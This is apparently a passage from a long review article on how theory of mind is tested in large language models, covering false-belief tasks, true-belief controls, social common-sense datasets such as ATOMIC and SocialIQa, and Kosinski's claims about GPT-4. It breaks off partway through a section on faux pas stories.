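# Stress tests of theory of mind in large language models

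## What is theory of mind, and how is it tested?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what others will do. A person uses it when she guesses that a colleague is looking for the keys in the wrong drawer because nobody told him they had been moved. Psychologists have studied this ability in chimpanzees, children and adults since the 1970s. In the early 2020s, computer scientists began giving the same tests, and new ones, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The results conflict, and much of the conflict comes from how the tests work.

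The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They defined having a theory of mind as when an individual "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung out of reach overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay behind a box that was sometimes full of cement blocks. Sarah then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on trials involving the cement blocks.

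The same objects appeared in every scene, so Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah was merely matching objects. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had climbed and reached for things all her life, or picking what she would have done herself. They preferred the explanation that Sarah understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they conceded that this experiment could not decide the matter. The same problem arises in later arguments about machines, because there is more than one way to arrive at a correct answer.

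Psychologists still disagree about terminology. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, gathered a panel of specialists who recommended "mentalizing" for the general ability. The panel reserved "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, reasoning from everyday psychological knowledge and rules of thumb. Researchers who study language models mostly still use "theory of mind" in its older, broader sense. They also tend to set aside the question of consciousness. For example, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, treat having the skill and acting as if one had it as equivalent.

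### The classic tests

*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts how the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others saw a problem with the chimpanzee work. An animal can sometimes predict what another will do without considering its beliefs. Suppose an animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal searching for food. It can predict that the other will look in the basket just from knowing the chocolate is there. A prediction is informative only when the other's belief differs from reality. In the false-belief task, the listener therefore hears a story in which a character believes something the listener knows to be untrue, and is then asked what the character thinks or will do.

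Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first one for children in 1983. Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it for use with autistic children, and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard. In the story, Sally drops a marble into her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box of her own. The tester then asks three questions:

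- Belief: where will Sally look for her marble? (In the basket.)
- Reality: where is the marble? (In the box.)
- Memory: where was the marble in the beginning? (In the basket.)

The last two questions help interpret the answer to the first. A child who gets them right but says that Sally will look in the box has followed the story and answered based on where the object really is, which is the typical error before about age four. A child who gets them wrong has not followed the story, so her answer about Sally reveals little. Psychologists call this kind of story an unexpected transfer task.

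An unexpected contents task uses a container with a misleading label. In the original, from 1987, a child is shown a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets, and says that there are sweets inside. The tester opens the tube to reveal a pencil, and the child has to say what she thought was in it before. Younger children typically fail to acknowledge their mistake. In other versions, the child has to say what a second person, who has not looked inside, thinks is in the tube. In a written version for language models, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and a character who cannot see the contents reads the label and believes that the bag holds chocolate.

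These are first-order questions, about someone's belief about the world. A second-order question is about someone's belief about another person's belief, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look. In the plain story the answer is again the basket, so a solver could get it right by repeating the first-order answer. Suppose instead that Sally peeps through the keyhole and Anne does not notice. Sally will now look in the box, while Anne still thinks she will look in the basket. More layers can be added, though Premack and Woodruff put the limit that people can comfortably handle at about four.

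Faux pas stories are closer to ordinary social life, and they call for a judgement about feelings as well as knowledge. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, give one about a job interview. Jeff has finished his interview and is sitting on a couch in the lobby. His two interviewers, Sarah and Tim, come out, and Sarah is saying that Jeff asked for far less money than he could have had and that they should make him an offer quickly. Then Tim notices Jeff and says goodbye to him. Four questions follow. Did someone say something that they should not have said? (Yes.) What was it? (The remark about his salary.) Who was interviewed? (Jeff.) Did Sarah know that Jeff was there? (No.)

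Scores depend heavily on how answers are counted. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 74% of such questions correctly, but it got all four right in only 27% of the stories. A joint score like this, which credits an item only if every answer about it is correct, is harder to get by luck. That 27% was the best result among the 15 models that Shapira and colleagues tested, and it was slightly below the 30% from always giving the most common answer.

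### True-belief controls

In each false-belief story above, the character is wrong, so a solver can answer all the first-order belief questions correctly by naming whichever place or substance is not the real one, without attributing a belief to anyone. A true-belief control detects this shortcut by changing one detail of the story so that the character's belief is correct. For example, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so she will look in the box. The rule "the character is wrong" fails this control, while the rule "people look where things are" passes it but fails the original story.

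Shapira and colleagues noted that the stories the psychologist Michal Kosinski used to support a prominent 2023 claim about language models contained no such controls, and wrote some. In their versions the label is correct, but the story still contains both candidate words. For instance, someone comes in looking for popcorn and finds a bag of chocolate labelled "chocolate".

Psychologists introduced true-belief controls to check that children under four, who fail false-belief tasks, could follow the story, and they could. But *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reviews studies in which children who begin to pass false-belief tasks at around four also begin to fail the controls, which they pass again only at eight to ten. The children who fail predict that a girl who watched the marble move will look for it in the old place.

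William Fabricius and his colleagues explain this by proposing that children assume people know about a thing, and act correctly, only if they can see it. In the usual control story, the girl watches the marble being moved, then leaves and comes back. She can no longer see the marble in its container, so children who follow this rule predict that she will make a mistake. The same rule gives them the right answer to every ordinary false-belief story without their having to think about beliefs. If Fabricius is right, researchers using the standard test have credited children with an understanding of belief about two years too early.

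Schidelko and Rakoczy attribute these errors to the question. They argue that when everyone present has watched the marble move, asking where the girl will look is so pointless that a child suspects a trick. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the key condition, the story had two characters, one who knew about the move and one who did not. This contrast gives the question a point, but children using the rule of thumb should still answer wrongly about the character who knew. The children answered correctly about both. Fabricius objected in 2026 that the older children had produced this result. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, replied that among children who had first passed a false-belief screening, every age group scored at least 75%. This answers the objection well, though the analysis was exploratory, and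 they accept that children who do understand belief may sometimes fall back on the rule.

A language model's success on false-belief stories alone is weak evidence of theory of mind. But a model may also fail a control because the question is odd, since a model trained on human writing could well have learned to expect that people ask about a belief when it is in doubt.

### What makes a test valid

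In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests and concluded that most do not require the test-taker to represent another's mental state. They set two conditions for a valid test.

The first condition, non-merging, requires the respondent's own mental state to differ from the other person's. If you and your brother both believe that the remote control is on the sofa, and you say that he thinks it is there, nobody can tell whether you consulted his belief or your own. A true-belief control fails this condition, so it is useful only alongside the matching false-belief version. Whether a language model has a belief of its own to merge is debatable. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a test built on conversations, avoids this problem by giving the model the whole text, so that it has information the character lacks.

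The second condition, mentalizing, is that a simpler process could not explain success on the test. Someone who recognises joy in a laughing face may only be telling one kind of face from another.

An animal can pass a test by responding to cues that the tester gives unintentionally. The standard example is Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Von Osten was not a fraud, and Hans could perform for strangers when von Osten was absent. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. He found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. People who knew the answer unconsciously made a tiny movement of the head or body as the taps reached the right number, and Hans, who was skilled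 at reading posture, stopped tapping when he saw it. To guard against such cues, Premack and Woodruff had the trainer hand Sarah the photographs in a box and leave the room, and Sarah rang a bell once she had chosen.

Cues in a text can let a language model answer correctly without reasoning about what anyone believes. Kim and colleagues give the example of a story that states outright that Carlos did not see the apple move and so does not know where it is. The right answer may also share more words with the story than the wrong one does, or the model's training text may have included the Sally-Anne test many times. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of success "Clever Hans".

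A child can also fail a theory-of-mind test without lacking theory of mind. Bloom and German point out that a child taking the Sally-Anne test has to follow two characters, remember two locations and grasp that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no false beliefs. Yet even two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and point to it more often if their parent was out of the room when it was put there. Different theory-of-mind tests also don't agree very well with one another in people. Gernsbacher and Yergeau, in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, document repeated cases in which their scores were unrelated.

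### Putting the question to a language model

A child can answer by pointing at the basket, but researchers have to choose how to get an answer from a language model, and their choice affects the score.

One way to test a language model is to compare the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The researcher gives it the story followed by "Sally will look for the marble in the" and checks whether "basket" or "box" is more probable. This requires access to the probabilities, which Shapira and colleagues did not have for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their study. A second way is to ask a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a letter. This is simple to mark, but the options include the right answer, and with two options a guess is right half the time.

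The third way is to let the model answer in its own words, which is how people normally use it. Researchers then need a way to judge the reply. Kim and colleagues had a program measure whether a reply was closer in meaning to a correct or an incorrect reference answer, and they added a check on shared words because nonsense sometimes passed the first measure. Researchers can also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, and this reasoning is called the chain of thought.

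Shapira and colleagues tested several models on the same 400 questions from SocialIQa, a test about motives and reactions in everyday situations, using different methods. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, scored 55% when scored by probabilities, 60% with multiple choice and 68% with a chain of thought. GPT-4 instead fell from 79% with multiple choice to 72% with a chain of thought. On computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, the choice of method changed no model's score by more than four points. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model with theory of mind should succeed whichever method is used. They grant that the most favourable method may reveal an ability that the others miss, but an ability that depends on the format is unreliable.

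Since then the choice has narrowed, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before every answer. De Haan and colleagues could switch this off entirely only in Claude, so it was the only model they examined that they could compare with and without it. They also marked the explanation along with the answer, taking it from the visible reasoning or from a follow-up question. Such explanations should be treated with some caution, because earlier work cited by de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models do not always write down the reasoning they actually used.

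### The dispute

Kosinski claimed in 2023 that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in newer language models, and a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck credited GPT-4 with a "very advanced" level of it. But Maarten Sap and colleagues had reported in 2022 that models lacked it, Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories made a model fail, and Shapira and colleagues found no model that did well on all six of their tests. By January 2026, de Haan and colleagues were reporting that reasoning models withstand such changes much better. They attributed this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. Both sides have real results to support them because a single model's scores vary so much between tests. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, correctly answered 96% of a set of two-option questions about the feelings of animated shapes,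 but got all four answers right in only 18% of the faux pas stories. Part of the gap arises because one lucky guess is more likely than four. Familiarity may also contribute, since scores were highest on the oldest tests, which had had the most time to end up in the models' training data. The tests may also require different abilities. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into deciding whether a situation calls for thinking about minds, and how deeply, and then drawing the correct inference. A model asked where Sally will look only has to do the second, while a model that has to notice unprompted that Jeff is within earshot must do both.

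## How did research on social common sense lead to these stress tests?

Some of the researchers who now stress-test language models began by trying to give computers social common sense, such as the knowledge that someone who is complimented will probably feel flattered. The work started in Seattle, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Yejin Choi held posts at both. Maarten Sap did his doctorate at Washington under Choi and Noah Smith, worked on social common sense as an intern at AI2, and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher after finishing in 2021. He then became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and kept a part-time post at AI2, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile of him.

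### Writing down what people take for granted

In *Event2Mind*, Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) collected nearly 25,000 short descriptions of events from stories, blogs and lists of idioms. They replaced names with placeholders, as in "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", so that one entry could stand for many situations. For each event, three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, said whether X acted on purpose and, if so, why, and how X and other people would feel afterwards. In the coffee example, X drinks it to wake up and feels alert afterwards, and nobody else is affected. But if X starts to yell at Y, Y may feel shocked or humiliated.

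The workers agreed only moderately on whether an event had an intent or a reaction at all. Rashkin and colleagues considered this acceptable because such questions rarely have a single right answer. For example, someone who has just taken a test may feel relieved, stressed or both.

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, expanded the idea to 877,108 if-then inferences about 24,313 events. An if-then inference starts from an event and adds something that probably came before it, will probably follow it, or describes the person who caused it. ATOMIC stores each one as an event, a relation and a short phrase. There are nine relations, and the team's example of a compliment illustrates seven of them:

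| Relation | If X pays Y a compliment, then ... |
|---|---|
| X's intent | X wanted to be nice |
| X's reaction | X will feel good |
| Others' reaction | Y will feel flattered |
| What X wants next | X will want to chat with Y |
| What others want next | Y will want to compliment X back |
| Effect on others | Y will smile |
| X's character | X is caring |

The other two relations are what X has to do beforehand and what happens to X as a result. To make Y's coffee, for example, X first needs to put coffee in the filter, and afterwards X gets thanked.

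ATOMIC's nine relations cover intentions, desires and feelings, but none is specifically about knowledge or belief. ATOMIC can record that Y is expected to feel flattered by the compliment, but it has no relation for recording that Y did not hear it.

Sap and colleagues paid people to write these phrases because writers tend to leave out what their readers already know, a tendency called reporting bias. A novelist whose character makes coffee has little reason to mention the filter, so a program that gathers facts from novels will tend to miss it. For each relation, up to three workers wrote up to four phrases about an event. Other workers checked a sample of the phrases and judged 86% of them valid.

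But no collection can list every event. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) further trained GPT, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2018, on ATOMIC so that it could generate phrases for new events. The model received an event and a relation, and the training raised the probability it assigned to each successive word of a phrase that a worker had written.

Human judges accepted 77.5% of the generator's first-choice phrases, compared with 86% of those written by people. The generator almost matched people on how X would feel (92% against 95%) but was well behind on how others would feel (70% against 86%). GPT's earlier training on ordinary text helped, so some social knowledge can evidently be learned from such text despite reporting bias. Judges accepted 56% of the generator's ten best candidates for each question, compared with 50% for an identical network trained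 only on ATOMIC.

### Turning the inferences into questions

Bosselut and colleagues needed people to judge the phrases COMET generated. Multiple-choice answers are much easier to mark, and for *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built a test of 37,588 multiple-choice questions from ATOMIC's events. Workers first turned an event into a sentence with names in it, such as "Alex spilled food all over the floor." Other workers added detail and wrote a question based on one of ATOMIC's relations, along with correct answers. When asked what Alex will want to do next, the test-taker should choose "mop up" over "taste the food" and "run around in the mess".

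People tend to write wrong answers in a different style from right ones, and a model can learn to spot the difference. The team therefore collected some of the wrong answers by asking workers a different question about the same story. For example, "have slippery hands" is a sensible answer when the question is what happened before Alex spilled the food, but it is wrong when the question is what Alex will want to do next.

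The best model tested was Google's BERT-large, trained on about 33,000 of the questions. It scored 64.5% on the test questions, compared with 84% for people and 33% for guessing. A version given the three answers without the story or question still chose correctly 45.5% of the time on a separate development set, so some clues remained in the wording. BERT also sometimes chose an answer that suited the wrong person. In one story, Aubrey is older and stronger but loses to Alex at arm wrestling. When asked how Alex would feel, BERT chose an answer that fitted Aubrey.

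SocialIQa was meant for training models as well as testing them. BERT did better on three other tests of common sense when it was trained on SocialIQa first. By 2021 another team had trained a model that scored 83% on SocialIQa, about the same as people. But a model trained on thousands of similar questions may have learned patterns specific to the test, so researchers also wanted to know how well a general language model would do without that training.

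### Generating false-belief stories

SocialIQa tests reasoning about motives and reactions, so Sap's group needed another test for beliefs. They used ToMi, which came from Facebook's AI laboratory. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, Le, Boureau and Nickel describe how a program generates ToMi's Sally-Anne stories.

The program picks a room, an object, two containers and two characters at random. Both characters enter the room, and the story says which container holds the object. In the simplest version, one character then moves the object to the other container and the other character leaves, in random order. The character who leaves has a true belief about where the object is if she saw the move, and a false belief if she left before it. The same sentences therefore produce a false-belief story or its control,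 depending on their order. In longer versions, the character who left can come back or go to another room.

The program tracks each character's beliefs as it writes, so it can label each story. It generates stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories, and discards any surplus. It also adds distractions, such as a third character who comes and goes or a remark that somebody likes the pumpkin, to make it harder for a solver to work out the answer from a sentence's position. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) had already shown the effect of distractions with an earlier set of stories, in which the models tested became notably less accurate when random sentences appeared.

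Generated stories still have weaknesses. When Sap's group ran the program, they found that the answer key for some belief questions gave the object's real location instead of where the character thought it was. They removed about one in seven of the generated test stories. A language model could also learn the patterns in the program's stories from enough examples. Melanie Sclar and others also found misleading patterns in existing tests in their work on SymbolicToM (2023), a method that tracks beliefs outside the language model.

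### Testing GPT-3

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave both tests to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They put solved questions before each new one, up to 35 for SocialIQa and 24 for ToMi, and took the answer to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. They did not train GPT-3 on either test.

On SocialIQa, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 55%, more than 30 percentage points below people. It consistently scored 5 to 15 points lower on questions about other characters than on questions about the main character. In one story, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer. Asked what Tracy will want to do next, GPT-3 answered "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want. The right answer was to let Aubrey know that she is appreciated.

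On ToMi, GPT-3 answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly once it had seen some examples, but no more than 60% of the questions about beliefs, where guessing would give 50%. Of the belief questions, 778 were about true beliefs and 564 about false ones, so always naming the object's last location would have scored 58%, just below GPT-3's best score. Sap and colleagues called GPT-3's results on both SocialIQa and ToMi well below human level, but gave a human score only for SocialIQa.

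The errors suggest that GPT-3 was sometimes following this rule. With four solved examples, it did best on true-belief questions and tended to name the object's last location. In one story, James leaves the playroom before Jackson moves some beans from a treasure chest to the pantry. GPT-3 answered that James would look in the pantry. With more than eight examples, it did about equally badly on true-belief and false-belief questions. It generally did worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

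GPT-3 answered the factual questions almost perfectly, so it had evidently kept track of where the beans were. This makes other explanations for its failure less likely, such as the odd locations of objects in generated stories. Sap and colleagues also pointed out that shortcuts in the tests would tend to raise a score, so they would be a bigger problem for a claim that the model had theory of mind than for a claim that it did not. They regarded success on both tests as necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind.

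### Why text might not be enough

Sap and colleagues traced the failures to how such models learn. GPT-3 had learned mostly from static text, their term for news articles, books, encyclopaedia entries and other documents written for a general audience. Because of reporting bias, this text leaves out much of what people ordinarily want and feel.

Static text also lacks things that people get from conversation. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "somewhere in the U.S.", she can infer that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't want to tell her, because otherwise he would have been more specific. A model gets only the words he used, not the alternatives he could have chosen. People in conversation also find out quickly whether the other person has understood, but a document gives a model no such feedback. And most texts follow one character at a time, so a model gets more information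 about that character's mental states than about anyone else's.

The last point fits GPT-3's trouble with secondary characters well, and COMET had also been weaker on other people's feelings. But Sap and colleagues presented their explanation as speculation and did not test it, for instance by training one model on articles and another on conversations. The explanation also fits the ToMi results less well. Those stories name every character and state every movement, so neither confusing pronouns nor missing facts about the scene can explain the errors. A model would still need to have learned that people don't usually know what happened while they were out of the room.

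They concluded that making models larger was probably not the most effective remedy, because the smaller versions of GPT-3 had scored only a little lower than the largest. They suggested adding text that spells out what characters intend and think, designing models that keep track of individual people, or letting models learn by interacting with others.

### From supplying knowledge to checking its use

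In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added results for newer models, using 400 questions from each test and no solved examples. GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIqa, within ten points of people, though it still did seven points worse on questions about secondary characters. It scored just 59% on ToMi's belief questions. At least on these tests, GPT-4 was clearly better at knowing how people usually react than at working out what a particular person believes.

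They warned against reading too much into the 79%. The SocialIQa questions they used were also in BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests, and OpenAI had acknowledged that some of BIG-Bench was in GPT-4's training data. They thought that training models to follow instructions and hold conversations might have raised the score, which would support their argument about static text, but leaked questions could have had the same effect. They also said their results debunked the claims by Kosinski and Bubeck's team that theory of mind had emerged. This conclusion was too strong, because low scores on ToMi showed only that GPT-4's ability was unreliable.

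In 2018 and 2019, the group mainly studied how to give machines social knowledge. By 2023, a model could plausibly describe what people want and feel without ATOMIC, but a single score could not show whether it would apply the same understanding to every character and every form of question. The group increasingly tested for that consistency. Sap and Choi worked with Shapira on the "Clever Hans" study, and both helped create the conversation test *FANTOM*.

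*FANTOM*'s first author, Hyunwoo Kim, had a degree in psychology and computer science and a doctorate from Seoul National University. He worked at AI2 before joining Choi at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The second, Melanie Sclar, was a doctoral student of Choi and Yulia Tsvetkov at Washington. From 2023 to 2025 she was also a visiting researcher at Meta, where she worked on theory-of-mind tests and on generating training data. The third, Xuhui Zhou, was Sap's doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon.

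Work on the older aim continued. At the same 2023 conference as *FANTOM*, Kim, Sap and Choi also presented SODA, a million-scale collection of dialogues generated with the help of social common sense, according to Seoul National University's list of Kim's publications.

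## What is the evidence for human-level performance?

The best-known claim that language models have reached human-level performance comes from Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The first version, posted in February 2023, had a bolder title, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. PNAS published the revised study in 2024. Other researchers have since compared models with people on irony, hints, nested beliefs and strategic games. The best models usually did well, but "human level" meant something different in almost every study.

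### The claim of emergence

Kosinski used "spontaneously emerged" to mean that nobody had deliberately built the ability in. Much of the text language models learn from describes characters who want things, suspect each other and make mistakes. A model that could infer what a character believes would predict the next word better, so training might produce this ability as a by-product. He pointed out that language models had already learned arithmetic and translation in this way. Theory of mind also seems to depend on language in people, and it develops late in those with little exposure to language.

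Michal Kosinski's first evidence was that davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in November 2022, solved 90% of his false-belief tasks. At the time, each task consisted of a false-belief story and its reversed version, with no true-belief controls. After reviewers criticised the tasks, he corrected the stories and added controls during 2023.

### Sixteen questions about a bag of popcorn

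The revised study has 40 tasks, half of them unexpected contents and half unexpected transfer. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, which checks that the model has followed the story, Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of something (the correct answer is "popcorn"). In the second, Sam calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something ("chocolate").

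Kosinski then changed the story in three ways that each made Sam's belief correct. To see how stable GPT-4's answers were, he had it continue the sentence about the phone call 1,000 times for each version:

| Version | What happens | Right answer | GPT-4 gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the wrong label and doesn't look inside | Chocolate | 100% |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before reading the wrong label | Popcorn | 88.5% |
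| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed protagonist | Sam's cousin tells her to ignore the wrong label, and she believes it | Popcorn | 99.6% |

No simple rule gets all four versions right. A solver that repeats the label, for example, will fail when Sam looks inside or hears from her cousin. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in every version, in case GPT-4 tended to write about people finding chocolate. This made eight stories with two questions each. A model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task, which a guesser would almost never do.

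The unexpected transfer tasks have the same design. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the controls, John watches the move, Mark tells him about it, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. When the story had said only that the bag was full of popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn, which was reasonable because nothing yet suggested that she was mistaken. The prediction began to shift towards "chocolate" when the story mentioned the label, and became certain when the story said that Sam had not looked inside.

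The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about contents and 60% of those about transfer. Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, at about the time the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

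The revisions lowered every score, but some much more than others. Davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories, and then to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. (Other figures also circulate. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives 90% for GPT-4 and 35% for davinci-003, probably from a version in between.)

Kosinski wrote in the study's change log that his conclusions had not changed. That is fair for GPT-4, but OpenAI had not yet released it when he made his original claim in February 2023. He based that claim on davinci-003, which ultimately scored below the average three-year-old. His critics were right about the evidence he had at the time, and the controls they wanted made his later case much stronger.

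### What Kosinski concluded

Kosinski considered three explanations for the correct answers. A model might remember similar stories, it might get the answer by chance or from patterns in the wording, or it might track what the characters believe. He thought the first two probably accounted for some answers but could not easily explain success on eight closely matched stories at once.

Kosinski left it to the reader to decide whether tracking beliefs in this way amounts to theory of mind. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer cannot understand language, by comparing it to an English speaker in a closed room who answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. The person appears to understand Chinese but doesn't. Kosinski accepted this, but thought the person was more like a single neuron than a whole network. He imagined replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's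 brain with a tiny room, whose operator followed instructions that reproduced exactly what the neuron did. He held that this brain would still understand Chinese, although none of the operators would. If he is right, a language model could have theory of mind even though each of its parts only follows rules. But the argument is no reason to think that GPT-4 in particular has it.

When Tomer Ullman made davinci-003 fail with small changes to the stories, Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures are weak evidence of how often a model fails. He added that a model might get a story about a transparent container wrong because it does not grasp transparency. But he accepted that future research might invalidate his tests. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for controls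 for more alternative explanations, such as learned associations. Researchers who study animals have gradually added such controls to their experiments.

### Comparing models with children

Kosinski reported that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds by solving 75% of his tasks, but he did not test any children. He took their average success on false-belief tasks from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. The models had to answer 16 questions correctly to pass each task, a stricter standard than the children faced. Six-year-olds also often fail true-belief controls, so they might have scored far below 75% on his full set. The comparison is therefore loose and may understate GPT-4's performance relative to children's.

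In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) gave the same tests to 11 models and to 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. The 37 children aged seven and eight took Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, in which characters say things that are not literally true. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a pile of books and says that she is happy with them. Children and models had to say whether her statement was true and explain why she made it, and two experts marked the explanations. The 36 children aged nine and ten took a third test, about nested beliefs.

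Across all the tests, GPT-4 scored well above the children on average, but most of the models scored below them. On the Sally-Anne tests, the children averaged 0.45 out of 1 on first-order questions and 0.225 on second-order ones, which van Duijn and colleagues acknowledge is low for seven- and eight-year-olds. The children had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them, so the scores partly measured how well they could write.

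The team also tested whether the models could handle unfamiliar wording by giving them the original Sally-Anne and Strange Stories tests, versions with new names and objects, and completely new stories that tested the same thing. Rewriting the Strange Stories made almost no difference to the larger models' performance, but rewriting the second-order Sally-Anne test did. In the original, an ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving his truck from the fountain to the swings, then tells Anne too without Sally knowing, so Sally should think that Anne has gone to the fountain. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored higher than the children on this story but substantially lower than them on a completely new one. There was only one such new story, so it could simply have been a hard one.

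### Irony, hints and white lies

False-belief stories test only a small part of theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults on five tests: false belief, faux pas, irony, hints and the Strange Stories. To understand a hint, the reader has to recognise that someone who says "It's a bit hot in here" near a closed window may want it opened.

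They gave each test to each model in 15 separate chats, and to about 50 people. Follow-up experiments brought the total number of people to 1,907. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same as people | Same as people | Same as people |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
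| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

GPT-4's lead over human participants was clear on the Strange Stories but only just statistically significant on irony and hints. It did about as well on new items written for the study as on published ones, so it was not merely repeating answers from its training data.

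The false-belief result is less informative, because people and models all scored close to 100%. Strachan and colleagues admit that new items are a weaker check here, since every false-belief story has the same structure, which a solver could exploit. They also suggest that the test may be easier for a model, because a person has to set aside her own knowledge of where the object is, while a model may have no perspective of its own to set aside. When they tested altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, but people also failed half of the alterations.

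The evidence on irony and white lies is steadier, since two teams found that large models handled new examples. Van Duijn and colleagues think models may be good at this because books and online forums are full of jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings. Models have also done well on tests of emotional intelligence. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a study in which six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. The human figure came from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the models and people did not take them under the same conditions.

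In other comparisons, how GPT-4 performed relative to people depended on the test. According to the review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Moghaddam and Honey found in 2023 that GPT-4 could reach 100% on stories that neuroscientists use to locate the brain regions involved in theory of mind. But another review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), describes a comparison in which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

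### Why GPT-4 did badly on faux pas

In one faux pas story that Strachan and colleagues used, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. GPT-4 recognised that such remarks would hurt. But when the team asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that this was unclear from the story, whereas the expected answer is no. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew.

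The team considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer that Lisa didn't know. It might think of this possibility but be unable to choose between it and others. Or it might consider this possibility the most likely but be unwilling to commit to it. To find out, the team asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation.

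However, "didn't know" was the right answer to every one of these questions, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have got full marks. The team therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one, Michael was awkward at school and wrote poetry. At a reunion ten years later, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. She says one of three things:

- She describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry, and hopes that he isn't there. (She probably hasn't recognised Michael.)
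- She asks where the bar is. (There is no way to tell.)
- She asks whether he still writes poetry. (She has probably recognised him.)

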